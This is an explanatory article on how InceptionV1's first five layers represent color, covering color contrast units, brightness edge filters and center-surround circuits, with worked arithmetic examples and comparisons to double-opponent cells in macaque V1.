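# How the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 process color

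## The network, its color input and how its units are studied

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and that year it won the classification contest built around ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Newer models overtook it long ago, but researchers who want to know how a network computes still study it because it is fairly small and people have already examined its first layers unit by unit. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), for example, analyzes its later layers.

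The network receives color as three numbers per pixel. Within the first five layers, some units respond to a hue next to its complement, some to a patch of one color inside another, and some to the absence of color. Many of their neighbors respond to a line or the edge of an object in much the same way whatever its hue. These units were learned in training, not designed, so an account of them has to explain how the weights produce them and why training kept some of the color information and dropped the rest.

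### Training and input

For the contest, the network learned from about 1.2 million photographs, each with one correct category. Training repeatedly compared the network's output with the correct category and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. The procedure did not specify color, edges or any other intermediate feature for the network to learn. Szegedy and colleagues changed their methods substantially in the months before the contest and found it hard to identify a single best way to train the network. One method that may be relevant to color is photometric distortion, which randomly changes the pixel values of the training images. It helped to some extent against overfitting (learning the training images too closely). Seven copies of the network together, each run on 144 crops of every image, missed the correct category in their top five guesses for 6.67% of the images.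 A single copy with a single crop missed it for 10.07%.

Each input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, minus the mean. The network has to compute hue and brightness from these three values. Suppose a unit multiplies red by 1, green by 1 and blue by −2, and adds up the products. If the mean is the same for each channel, a gray pixel has three equal values and the sum is zero. If the means differ, every gray pixel gives the same constant, which the unit can cancel. A yellow pixel with the values 100, 100 and −100 gives 400, and a blue one with −100, −100 and 100 gives −400. If all three multipliers were 1, the sum would follow brightness instead.

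### The five early layers

A convolutional layer applies such weighted sums to small windows of its input. The weights of one unit form a block, with a width, a height and a depth equal to the number of input channels, as *Visualizing Weights* describes them. The unit slides this block over the whole image and computes one value at each position:

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} w_k(i,j,c)\,h(x+i,\,y+j,\,c)\Big)$$

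Here $h$ is the input to the layer, $w_k$ the weights of unit $k$, and $b_k$ a constant that training also sets. The index $c$ runs over red, green and blue in the first layer, and over the units of the previous layer in later ones. A first-layer unit has 147 weights, one for each of the three color channels at each pixel in a 7 by 7 window, and the same weights apply everywhere in the image. "Unit" therefore means a whole channel, with its map of responses, and not a single position in that map.

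The $\max(0,\cdot)$ is rectification (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero, so the unit in the example above outputs 400 for yellow and 0 for blue. To register blue as well, the network needs another unit with the signs reversed.

The circuits researchers, who trace how units connect through their weights, have their own names for the layers. The table below matches these names to the layers in the architecture table of Szegedy and colleagues. The last column gives the width of the image region that can affect a unit at one position, calculated from the filter sizes and step sizes.

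| Layer | Filter size | Units | Output grid | Widest field of view, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 256 | 28×28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 480 | 28×28 | 91 |

Together, these layers have 1,056 units. The grid shrinks because conv2d0 moves its window two pixels at a time and because max-pooling steps follow conv2d0 and conv2d2. Each of these steps keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighborhood and halves the grid's width and height. The 1×1 filters of conv2d1 mix the 64 pooled signals at each position without comparing neighboring positions, so conv2d2 is the first layer after conv2d0 that can detect new spatial patterns.

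From mixed3a on, each layer is a block of four branches that process the same input in parallel. In mixed3a, a branch with 1×1 filters supplies 64 units, one with 3×3 filters supplies 128, one with 5×5 filters supplies 32, and one that pools before applying 1×1 filters supplies 32. The corresponding numbers in mixed3b, in the same order, are 128, 192, 96 and 64. No branch receives information from another until the block joins their outputs into one stack.

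Large filters over many channels require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels. In mixed3a, the 5×5 units receive input from the 192 units of conv2d2 through only 16 intermediate channels. In diagrams of these branches, researchers usually multiply the 1×1 weights by the larger filter and show the product as one set of weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits approach, that this leaves out the rectification between the two steps.

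### How researchers decide what a unit detects

One method of studying a unit is feature visualization. It starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the unit's response, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that response, and repeats. The result is a synthetic image that activates the unit strongly. Without further constraints, this image tends to look meaningless to people. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another classifier. The network labels the image a bell pepper, although a person sees only fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore add constraints that favor natural-looking images, and these constraints shape part of what appears in the final image.

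A simpler method uses dataset examples: researchers run many real photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of one family of units, treats this method as irreplaceable and also plots the unit's sums before rectification. These sums show whether an inactive unit was close to activating or strongly inhibited, while rectification turns both cases into zero. For a color unit, researchers can check whether the photographs that activate it most strongly share a hue or only a shape.

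Researchers can also study a unit through its weights. In conv2d0, the weights connect directly to red, green and blue pixel values, so they can be displayed as a small color image. In later layers, interpreting a weight requires knowing what the earlier unit detects. A positive weight lets that unit excite the later one, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the later one. The weights leading out of a unit show which later units use it.

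Few units have been tested as thoroughly as curve detectors, which Olah and colleagues studied with these methods and four more tests. They drew artificial curves, rotated photographs to see whether the next unit in the family responded instead, checked whether the later units that use curve detectors plausibly need curves, and rebuilt the detector by setting weights by hand according to their own account of it.

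*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit and picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were synthetic feature visualizations and 92% when they were natural photographs, where guessing gives 50%. So feature visualizations carry information, but less than natural photographs do. The task was about as easy as it can be, because the two photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

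Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, are more critical of synthetic images. They took images made for the network's final category units and compared the activity these caused in each layer with the activity caused by real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, a category's synthetic images and its real photographs caused activity about as dissimilar as photographs from unrelated categories did. Because the test used images made for the last layer, it does not show that images made for early color units are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the input at which a function peaks tells one very little about its values elsewhere. If the picture for some unit is a saturated orange, that leaves open how the unit responds to brown or gray.

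Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that an optimized image gives no information about a unit's invariances. This is probably the most serious gap for color, because the image doesn't show whether the unit requires that hue or would respond just as well to another. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. In the first few layers, the weights can supply much of that evidence, which is a reason to trust accounts of early color units more than accounts of late ones.

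Some units don't fit any single description. One in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suspect that such mixtures result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Gorton (2024) has applied sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the mixed features, to the same five layers.

### The families of color units

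In 2020 Olah and colleagues also sorted all 1,056 units into families. A family is a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one pattern in several orientations or hues. They call the families ad hoc. Some they suspect of being real groupings, others they regard as categories of convenience, and the work behind the labels varies from whole articles on a few units to a few minutes on many others. The families are best read as working categories. Those that concern color appear in this order:

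| Family | conv2d0 | conv2d1 | conv2d2 | mixed3a | mixed3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color contrast: one hue beside a roughly complementary one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Color center-surround: one hue in the middle, a contrasting one around it | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Black-and-white detection: absence of color, alone or beside a colored area | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The table shows where each family occurs, but not how many units belong to it. According to *Distill*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the units in conv2d0 detect either lines or contrasting colors. The summary gives no separate figure for color.

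### Invariance and equivariance

Two terms describe what happens to a unit, or to a family, when the image changes in some systematic way. Write $g$ for the change and $f(x)$ for the response to image $x$. The response is invariant if the change makes no difference to it:

$$f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$$

It is equivariant if changing the image has the same effect as a corresponding change among the responses:

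$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

A family of units is hue-equivariant if turning every hue in an image by the same angle around the color wheel changes which unit responds, while the family as a whole still detects the pattern. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows one center-surround unit that detects green surrounded by purple and another that detects purple surrounded by green. An image that activated the green-centered unit should activate the purple-centered one after its hues are turned by 180 degrees.

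Their example of hue invariance is a horizontal line detector. Color contrasts of all hues excite it, as long as the border between the two colors is horizontal, so rotating the hues should leave its response roughly unchanged.

Real families fit the definitions only approximately. Olah and colleagues mention families with holes, where a unit expected from the pattern is missing. A family with a few hues can also match a rotation of the color wheel only in coarse steps.

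Hue-invariant units can treat color in quite different ways. Take a photograph of a red tulip, a copy with the hues shifted so that the tulip is green, and a gray copy, all with the same pattern of light and dark. A brightness edge filter responds to the tulip's outline about equally in all three, because color hardly affects it. A black-and-white unit responds to the gray copy but stays near zero for the red and green tulips. It depends heavily on color, because any hue suppresses it. A unit that every hue activates equally responds to the red and green tulips but not to the gray copy. Olah and colleagues describe a signal of this kind, a weighted combination of units that they call a generic color factor. Telling these three kinds of response apart requires the gray copy, because each is about the same for the red and green tulips.

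## Color contrast units and brightness edge filters in the first two layers

In the first layer, conv2d0, a unit's weights on red, green and blue determine whether it responds to color or to brightness. Two simplified filters show how. Each compares the left half of a small window with the right half, where each half is a single color with channel values from 0 to 1.

The color filter multiplies the red, green and blue values on the left by +1, −0.5 and −0.5, and those on the right by the opposite numbers, −1, +0.5 and +0.5. The brightness filter multiplies every channel by 1/3 on the left and by −1/3 on the right. If the left half is white (1, 1, 1) and the right half black (0, 0, 0), the sums are

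$$\text{color: } (1-0.5-0.5)-0=0 \qquad\quad \text{brightness: } \left(\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac13\right)-0=1$$

If the left half is pure red (1, 0, 0) and the right half pure green (0, 1, 0), they are

$$\text{color: } 1+0.5=1.5 \qquad\quad \text{brightness: } \tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

The color filter does not respond to the strongest edge possible in a gray picture, and the brightness filter does not respond to an edge that most people would easily notice. Brightness here means the unweighted average of the three color channels, although pure green looks lighter to people than pure red. InceptionV1 subtracts a mean from its pixel values, but this changes neither result, because it subtracts the same amount from both sides of the edge and the filter's opposite weights cancel it.

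The same arithmetic gives the responses to other edges. These are the sums before rectification, which turns the negative ones into zero:

| Left half | Right half | Color filter | Brightness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | black | 0 | 1 |
| black | white | 0 | −1 |
| red | green | 1.5 | 0 |
| green | red | −1.5 | 0 |
| red | cyan | 2 | −1/3 |
| red | middle gray | 1 | −1/6 |
| blue | green | 0 | 0 |
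| red | red | 0 | 0 |

### Weights that sum to zero cancel gray

At a position with weights $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$, a gray pixel with the value $v$ in every channel contributes

$$v\,(w_R+w_G+w_B)$$

and this is zero for every shade of gray if the three weights add up to zero. If they do so at all 49 positions of a conv2d0 filter, no pattern of grays can change the unit's response, however sharp its edges.

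Equal weights instead make the response depend only on the total of the three channels, so the filter can't distinguish two colors with the same total. But most pairs of colors have different totals. For example, cyan beside red gives the brightness filter a sum of 1/3, because cyan has two channels at full strength and red has one. A brightness edge filter can therefore respond to many colored edges, but only to the difference in brightness across them.

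The zero for red beside red comes instead from the weights on the right cancelling those on the left. Neuroscientists call cells double-opponent if they respond strongly to patterns of color but weakly or not at all to a single color filling their view (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020, *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*). The color filter fits that description.

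Red beside cyan gives the largest sum in the table, and no other pair of colors can exceed it. A weighted sum is largest when every channel with a positive weight is at its maximum and every channel with a negative weight is at its minimum. This gives red on the left and, because the signs are reversed, its complement cyan on the right. Weights of +1, −0.1 and −0.9 would lead to the same pair, so the color that excites a unit most is only a coarse guide to its weights. That color tends to be one of the six fully saturated hues in which each channel is either fully on or fully off: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. In small networks that Harris and colleagues built to classify tiny photographs, the most exciting and most inhibiting hues were already at these values before any training, so some of the regularity in the preferred hues comes from the format of the input.

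The table also shows that a single color filter can miss an edge between two colors. It gives zero for blue beside green, so the network needs color filters for other hues. A filter with weights of 0, −1 and +1 on the left and their opposites on the right gives 2 for that edge. The output of a single color filter also does not distinguish a color beside gray from two weak complementary colors side by side. Red beside gray gives 1, and so does pale red (1, 0.5, 0.5) beside pale cyan (0.5, 1, 1).

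### The units of conv2d0

Most units in conv2d0 resemble either a color contrast unit or a brightness edge filter. About ten of the 64 fit neither description, by the count in Dynamically Typed. The circuits researchers have found the same two kinds in the first layer of every vision model they examined. In AlexNet, an earlier classifier whose first layer is split in two, the two kinds ended up in different halves.

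The brightness edge filters, also known as Gabor filters, have weights that form parallel light and dark bands, which fade out toward the border of the window. They come in many orientations, and nearly all have a partner with the opposite weights. The partner responds where rectification sets the first unit's output to zero. A single edge can activate either unit, depending on its position, because the weighted sum changes sign as the edge moves from one band to the next.

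Color contrast units and brightness edge filters are both messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks. For example, a color filter's weights may not quite cancel. A filter with red, green and blue weights of +1, −0.3 and −0.3 on the left and their opposites on the right would give 1.3 for red beside green, and 0.4 instead of 0 for white beside black. It would still respond mainly to color in a test with saturated colors, but it would also respond to gray edges.

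The reason is probably weak training signals, although there is no way to be sure. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradients are computed backward from the output, and in a network of 22 layers they can be faint or noisy by the time they reach the first. Szegedy and colleagues were concerned about this, and during training they attached two small extra classifiers to middle layers, partly to strengthen the gradient. They multiplied the errors of these classifiers by 0.3 and discarded both classifiers after training. They did not yet have batch normalization, which makes deep networks much easier to train by rescaling each unit's signals to a common average and spread over a batch of training images.

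TF-Slim, a library for defining models in TensorFlow, has a second version of InceptionV1 that uses batch normalization. This version's first-layer weights are cleaner than the original's, so Olah and colleagues displayed them instead. They think batch normalization is the likely reason the weights are cleaner. The comparison fits that explanation, but the two networks were trained separately and may differ in other ways. Retraining the original with batch normalization as the only change would be a stricter test.

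### Why photographs favor the split

Separate filters for color and brightness are efficient because the red, green and blue channels of a photograph usually rise and fall together. They do so because a change from sunlight to shadow affects all three. Three filters that each copied one channel would mostly repeat one another. A brightness filter records what the channels share, and color filters record the much smaller differences between them.

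Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, measured how small these differences are for the human eye. They photographed 12 scenes of foliage in Maryland and Australia at 43 wavelengths and computed how the eye's three types of cones, sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths, would respond at each pixel. They took logarithms of the responses and found three uncorrelated directions of variation. The first was almost exactly L + M + S, which is brightness. The second was L + M − 2S, or yellow against blue, and the third was L − M, or red against green. The standard deviations along the three were in the ratio 47 : 9.8 : 1.

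Some kind of color opposition is unavoidable here. If three signals all correlate positively, the main direction of variation has three weights of the same sign, so any direction perpendicular to it must mix positive and negative weights. The near-equal weights of the first direction and the very unequal spreads are therefore more informative. Ruderman and colleagues repeated the analysis on patches of 3 by 3 pixels, where patterns could have mixed brightness with color, but each one was purely gray, purely blue-yellow or purely red-green.

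In InceptionV1's training images, as in cone responses, brightness varies much more than color. The source code of ChainerCV, a computer vision library, lists values computed from ImageNet's red, green and blue channels. The main direction of variation, brightness, weights the three channels almost equally and accounts for about 90% of the variance. The two color directions account for the rest. For the messy filter with weights of +1, −0.3 and −0.3, these values imply a standard deviation at a single pixel of about 0.11 from brightness and 0.13 from color. The filter looks clearly colored, but its output would vary almost as much with brightness as with color. A filter's weights therefore have to cancel gray rather precisely to measure color reliably in photographs.

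A similar split can arise without category labels. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent signals, produced edge filters for dark-light, yellow-blue and red-green from natural images alone. InceptionV1 learned only from classification errors, so its training may have produced the same arrangement through a different process.

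### Turning a color contrast unit and shifting its hue

Color contrast units vary in two ways, by hue and by orientation, and the two are linked. Take the color filter with red on the left and cyan on the right. Turning it by 180 degrees puts cyan on the left and red on the right. Shifting its hues by 180 degrees, which replaces each with its complement, does exactly the same. Olah and colleagues write this as

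$$(\text{hue}+180^\circ,\ \text{orientation})=(\text{hue},\ \text{orientation}+180^\circ)$$

There are therefore half as many distinct units as combinations of hue and orientation. Six hues spaced 60 degrees apart and eight orientations spaced 45 degrees apart make 48 combinations, but each filter appears twice, so only 24 are distinct. A chart of these units needs the full circle of orientations but only half of the color wheel. Beyond that half, the chart repeats from the beginning with every orientation rotated by 180 degrees.

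A few hues are enough, because each color filter responds to a broad range. For color differences of equal strength, the sum is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the filter's hue and the hue of the difference, so it reaches zero at 90 degrees. The red filter gives 2 for red beside cyan. A yellow filter, 60 degrees away on the color wheel, has weights of +0.5, +0.5 and −1 on the left and their opposites on the right, and gives 1 for the same edge. Using only a few hues leaves more of the layer's 64 units for brightness edges, which it has to cover in many orientations and widths.

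The symmetry provides a simple check on any unit that seems to detect color contrast. Rotating a photograph 180 degrees and replacing every hue with its complement leaves an ideal color contrast unit's response unchanged at the corresponding place in the image. If a unit instead detects a step from light to dark, its response to an edge in a gray photograph drops to zero, because the rotation swaps the light and dark sides and the hue change has no effect.

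The rule holds exactly only when one half of the filter is the negative of the other. In real units, the hues on the two sides are only roughly complementary, and the sides can differ in width. The rule also fails for other layouts. For example, a red stripe with cyan on both sides looks the same after half a turn, but replacing each hue with its complement gives a cyan stripe with red on both sides. A set of stripe filters therefore has to cover the whole range of hues.

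### What conv2d1 adds

The second layer, conv2d1, can only combine signals at the same position. The architecture table of Szegedy and colleagues lists it as a reduction step, but it keeps the number of channels at 64. Each conv2d1 unit has one weight for each conv2d0 unit, so 64 weights and a constant describe how it uses them.

A conv2d1 unit can add color filters of similar hues or orientations, or subtract one signal from another. Subtraction could remove some of the brightness response from first-layer color filters. For example, the imperfect color filter above gives 0.4 for white beside black and 1.3 for red beside green, while the brightness filter gives 1 and 0. Subtracting 0.4 times the brightness filter's output from the color filter's output leaves 0 and 1.3. But a conv2d1 unit cannot check whether a border continues at the next position, turns a corner or closes into a ring.

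The color contrast units of conv2d1 respond to much the same patterns as those of conv2d0, but they tolerate more variation in a border's position and tilt. The tolerance for position comes from the max-pooling step between the two layers. Suppose a conv2d0 unit outputs 0.4, 1.8 and 0.5 at three neighboring positions across a red-cyan border. Pooling keeps only the 1.8. Conv2d0 computes a value at every second pixel, so if the border moves two pixels to the right, the 1.8 moves one position. The pooled value stays the same as long as the new position is in the same pooling neighborhood.

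Pooling also discards information. It keeps the largest value of each of the 64 signals separately, and these maxima can come from different places in the neighborhood. A conv2d1 unit can therefore receive the same strong signals from a color filter and a brightness filter whether the two responded to the same edge or to two edges a few pixels apart.

Adding the outputs of units with different preferred orientations can make the response less sensitive to orientation. For example, two conv2d0 units might respond to the same hues but prefer orientations 45 degrees apart. Suppose each unit outputs 1 for a border at its preferred angle, and its output falls linearly to 0.5 at 45 degrees away and 0 at 90 degrees. The sum is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 at either preferred angle and 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 halfway between them. It stays at 1.5 throughout that 45-degree range, while each unit's own output changes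 by half.

The information a conv2d1 unit loses depends on which filters it adds together. Adding two filters with neighboring orientations preserves the information about which side of a border is red, but adding the red-cyan filter to its opposite would make the unit respond to the border regardless of which side is red. Complex Gabor units in the same layer similarly respond to brightness edges regardless of which side is lighter.

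At least one unit in conv2d1, unit 44, responds to both color and brightness, and the circuits researchers could not assign it to any family. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder with four times as many features as the layer has units. It split unit 44 into brightness gradients in several orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor patterns. One of the resulting features responds fairly consistently to a brightness gradient, although unit 44, the unit most involved in it, also responds to color. Gorton presents this as an example from early work, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many of the other 63 units combine color and brightness.

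## Units for one color surrounded by another

A unit in the third layer, conv2d2, combines signals from a 3 by 3 square of neighboring positions in conv2d1. It can therefore respond to a color border that forms a closed ring, as color center-surround units do.

Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds two center-surround units, one for green surrounded by purple and one for purple surrounded by green. Several color contrast units, which respond to green beside purple at different orientations, connect to both. Rotating the image changes the responses of the contrast units but changes those of the center-surround units little.

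### Four borders around a spot

A simplified case shows why this works. Place four contrast units around a center, to the left, to the right, above and below. Each responds to a border with green on its inner side and purple on its outer side, so the one on the left responds to purple on the left and green on the right. Suppose each outputs 1 for its preferred border and 0 for everything else. The green-centered unit adds the four outputs, subtracts 3 and rectifies the result:

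$$y=\max(0,\;u_{\text{left}}+u_{\text{right}}+u_{\text{above}}+u_{\text{below}}-3)$$

| Pattern | Left | Right | Above | Below | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform green or uniform purple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one straight border, green on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| upright green stripe on purple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| upper end of a green stripe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
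| green disc on purple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| purple disc on green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold of 3 corresponds to the constant $b_k$ that training sets for each unit. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit would output 2.5 for the disc, but it would also output 0.5 for the stripe and 1.5 for the stripe's end. A straight border at 45 degrees could partly activate two of the contrast units, but their total activation would still be below 2.

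The purple-centered unit can use the same four contrast units at opposite positions, because the network computes every unit at every position. For example, the contrast unit for purple on the left and green on the right responds to both the left side of a green spot and the right side of a purple one. This follows from the symmetry between hue and orientation in color contrast units.

The arrangement also limits the size of the spot. Neighboring positions in conv2d1 are four pixels apart in the input image, so opposite sides of the 3 by 3 square are eight pixels apart. If the green disc is much wider than this, its border lies outside the square, and the inside of the disc gives zero like any uniform field. The limit is approximate because the contrast units tolerate some change in a border's position.

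### Inhibition and graded responses

Unlike this sketch, the trained weights include inhibition. Olah and colleagues draw the weights from each contrast unit as a small map of excitation and inhibition, without numerical values. The map rotates with the unit's orientation. They compare the circuit with one for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. In that circuit, one signal for fine texture feeds several detectors, and its weights rotate from one detector to the next. In the color circuit, several contrast units with different orientations feed one detector, through "literally the same weight pattern transposed".

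This suggests that a contrast unit excites the green-centered unit from the side where the contrast unit's green half faces the center, and inhibits it from the opposite side, where the green half faces outward. With inhibitory weights of −1 in the sketch, a green disc on purple still gives a sum of 4, but a purple disc on green gives −4 instead of 0.

Inhibition makes the most difference for fine mixtures of the two colors. Because of the max-pooling before conv2d1, a fine speckle of green and purple can activate a contrast unit and its opposite at the same position. If all of these units output 1 everywhere, excitation alone gives a sum of 4, the same as for the disc, but inhibition adds a −1 for each +1 and brings the sum to 0.

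Inhibition can also undo some of the effect of rectification. If $s$ is a contrast unit's sum before rectification, the opposite unit's sum is $-s$, and subtracting one output from the other gives

$$\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)=s$$

The center-surround unit then has access to the strength of the contrast in both directions. This can be only approximately true in the real network, because pooling comes in between and few pairs of units are exact opposites.

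Real contrast units also give graded responses, which makes it harder to choose a threshold. In the simplified filters for conv2d0, a color beside gray gave half the response of the same color beside its complement. Four borders between green and gray would therefore give the green-centered unit a sum of 2, the same as a green stripe on purple. With a threshold of 3, the unit would miss a green spot on gray, but lowering the threshold enough to detect the spot would make the unit also respond to the ends of saturated stripes, because the sum depends on both the number of borders and their strength. Photographs of green spots on gray backgrounds could show where a real unit's threshold lies.

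The sketch also shows only a few contrast units and omits whatever the other units in conv2d1 contribute. A conv2d2 unit has 9 weights for each of the 64 units in conv2d1, or 576 in all. The circuits researchers rebuilt curve detectors by hand, but Olah and colleagues do not report doing the same for the color circuit, so the evidence for it is the regular pattern in the weights.

### What the unit keeps and what it discards

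If the image in the four-unit sketch rotates 90 degrees around the center, the borders change places and the contrast units' outputs do too, so their sum stays the same. For a disc, the sum is the same at every angle. For a square or an oval spot, the response may change a little at angles between the 90-degree steps, but it changes less if the circuit includes more orientations. The 3 by 3 square has eight positions around its center, enough for one border every 45 degrees.

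The center-surround unit tolerates rotation, but it still depends on hue as its inputs do, because all the contrast units in the sum prefer the same pair of hues. If each contrast unit's response falls off with the cosine of the hue difference, as it did for the simplified filters, a shift of 60 degrees around the color wheel halves all four outputs, and a shift of 90 degrees brings them to zero.

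Six center-surround units cover six hues, compared with 24 color contrast units in eight orientations. The center-surround units do have to cover the whole color wheel, because rotating an image of a green spot on purple never produces a purple spot on green. Their output doesn't specify where the border runs or which way it faces, so a later layer that uses this information has to get it from other units.

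### The family in later layers

Center-surround units appear again in mixed3a and mixed3b. In mixed3b they look simple compared with the layer's detectors for object boundaries and even its crude detectors for small heads. A few have centers or surrounds that respond to the absence of color. Olah and colleagues found color center-surround units up to "the seventh or even eighth layer", which by the same count are mixed4b and mixed4c, but they don't say how many there are at that depth.

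The later units can respond to larger spots. Positions in the input to mixed3a are eight pixels apart, so opposite sides of a 5 by 5 filter are 32 pixels apart, four times the distance in conv2d2. By the seventh layer, the widest possible field of view exceeds the 224-pixel width of the input image. A unit there could respond to a whole colored object against its background, though the field of view alone does not show that any do.

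One reason for the family to recur is that InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer. If a unit in the eighth layer depends on hue, every layer before it has to pass some information about hue along. Olah and colleagues show part of how this happens in a circuit that connects center-surround units in one layer to center-surround units in the next. Its weights depend on how far apart the two units' hues are on the color wheel:

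| Difference between the two hues | Weight |
|---|---|
| none | excitatory |
| small | inhibitory |
| large | close to zero, but inhibitory in earlier layers |

A numerical example shows what these weights can do. Take six units in the earlier layer, with center hues 60 degrees apart, and show them a red spot on cyan. If their tuning follows the cosine, the red-centered unit outputs 1, the yellow-centered and magenta-centered ones 0.5 each, and the other three 0. Each unit in the next layer adds the output of its own hue with a weight of 1 and those of the two neighboring hues with a weight of −0.5. The sums for red and yellow are

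$$\text{red: } 1-0.5\,(0.5+0.5)=0.5 \qquad\quad \text{yellow: } 0.5-0.5\,(1+0)=0$$

Magenta also gives 0, and the other hues give 0 after rectification. Three units responded in the earlier layer, but only one responds in the later layer. The later layer still responds to hues between red and yellow. For a spot whose hue is halfway between the two, its red and yellow units both output about 0.43.

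In this example, a weight between red and cyan would have no effect, because the cyan-centered unit outputs 0 for a red spot and the red-centered one outputs 0 for a cyan spot. Earlier layers may not separate hues so cleanly. Suppose the red-centered input unit outputs 0.2 for a cyan spot because its weights are slightly off. A weight of −0.2 from the cyan-centered unit, which outputs 1, would cancel this error. This fits Olah and colleagues' explanation for the change with depth, which is that by later layers the network has already distinguished very different colors, and inhibition focuses on similar ones.

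Two layers of six units have 36 connections between them, but the hues of two connected units can differ only by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees. If the weight depends only on this difference, four numbers describe the whole circuit. Rotating all the hues by 60 degrees then exchanges the units but leaves the table of weights unchanged, which makes the circuit hue-equivariant.

Olah and colleagues say they chose these units because their circuit is straightforward. Other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The example therefore shows that the network contains a circuit of this kind, but not how much of the network's color information travels through such circuits.

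### Double-opponent cells in the visual cortex

The nearest biological counterpart to these units is the double-opponent cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Each cell responds to one region of the visual field, called its receptive field, so it corresponds to a single position in a unit's map of responses.

In the classic picture, a color-sensitive cell has a round receptive field with, for example, red in the center and green around it. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* models this in two steps. The first step turns the red, green and blue values into two color signals, $(R-G)/2$ for red against green and $(R+G)/2-B$ for yellow against blue. The second applies the same round filter, which has a center of one sign and a ring of the opposite sign, to each signal. Such a cell would closely resemble a color center-surround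 unit in InceptionV1.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether most double-opponent cells look like this. *The role of macaque V1 neurons in spatiochromatic processing and behavior* (De, 2020) reviews the dispute and links it partly to the choice of stimuli. Early studies mostly used circular spots of light and reported round center-surround fields. Studies with striped gratings found that most of the cells prefer an orientation, and studies with small isolated patches found round centers with crescent-shaped surrounds. *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1* (Yeh, 2017) compared gratings with isolated patches on 206 recorded units. Gratings gave more elongated receptive fields with more subregions, so part of the disagreement comes from the method.

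De and Horwitz (2021), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, used colored white noise, in which every pixel changes at random. Averaging the patterns that came just before a cell fired gives an estimate of its receptive field. They then fitted each estimate with competing formulas. One was a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a broad round bump from a narrow one. With $r$ as the distance from the center, it has the form

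$$f(r)=A_c\,e^{-r^2/\sigma_c^2}-A_s\,e^{-r^2/\sigma_s^2}$$

where $A_c$ and $A_s$ set the strengths of center and surround, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ their widths. It depends only on distance, so it can't describe a cell that prefers one orientation. The other main candidate was a Gabor function, a wave that fades out toward the edges, which can have one color on one side and the opposite color on the other.

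The Gabor function was more accurate for most double-opponent cells. De and Horwitz consider this result incompatible with a center-surround organization. A modified difference of Gaussians did nearly as well. Its two Gaussians can have different centers, which turns the surround into a crescent.

An earlier version of this analysis, in De's dissertation, covers 132 double-opponent cells and 72 simple cells, which respond to oriented edges in brightness. The Gabor function fitted 139 of these 204 cells better than the other formula did. Its advantage was clear for simple cells and for the 46 double-opponent cells with substantial input from short-wavelength cones. For the other 86 double-opponent cells, which compare long with medium wavelengths, the advantage was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some double-opponent cells had nearly circular centers and diffuse surrounds, and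 for one of these the two formulas fitted almost equally well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.91.

Some double-opponent cells resemble the network's center-surround units, but the typical one is probably closer to the color contrast units in conv2d0 and conv2d1, which compare one side with the other. Both kinds of unit qualify as double-opponent because both cancel a uniform color, so the term doesn't distinguish between their shapes.

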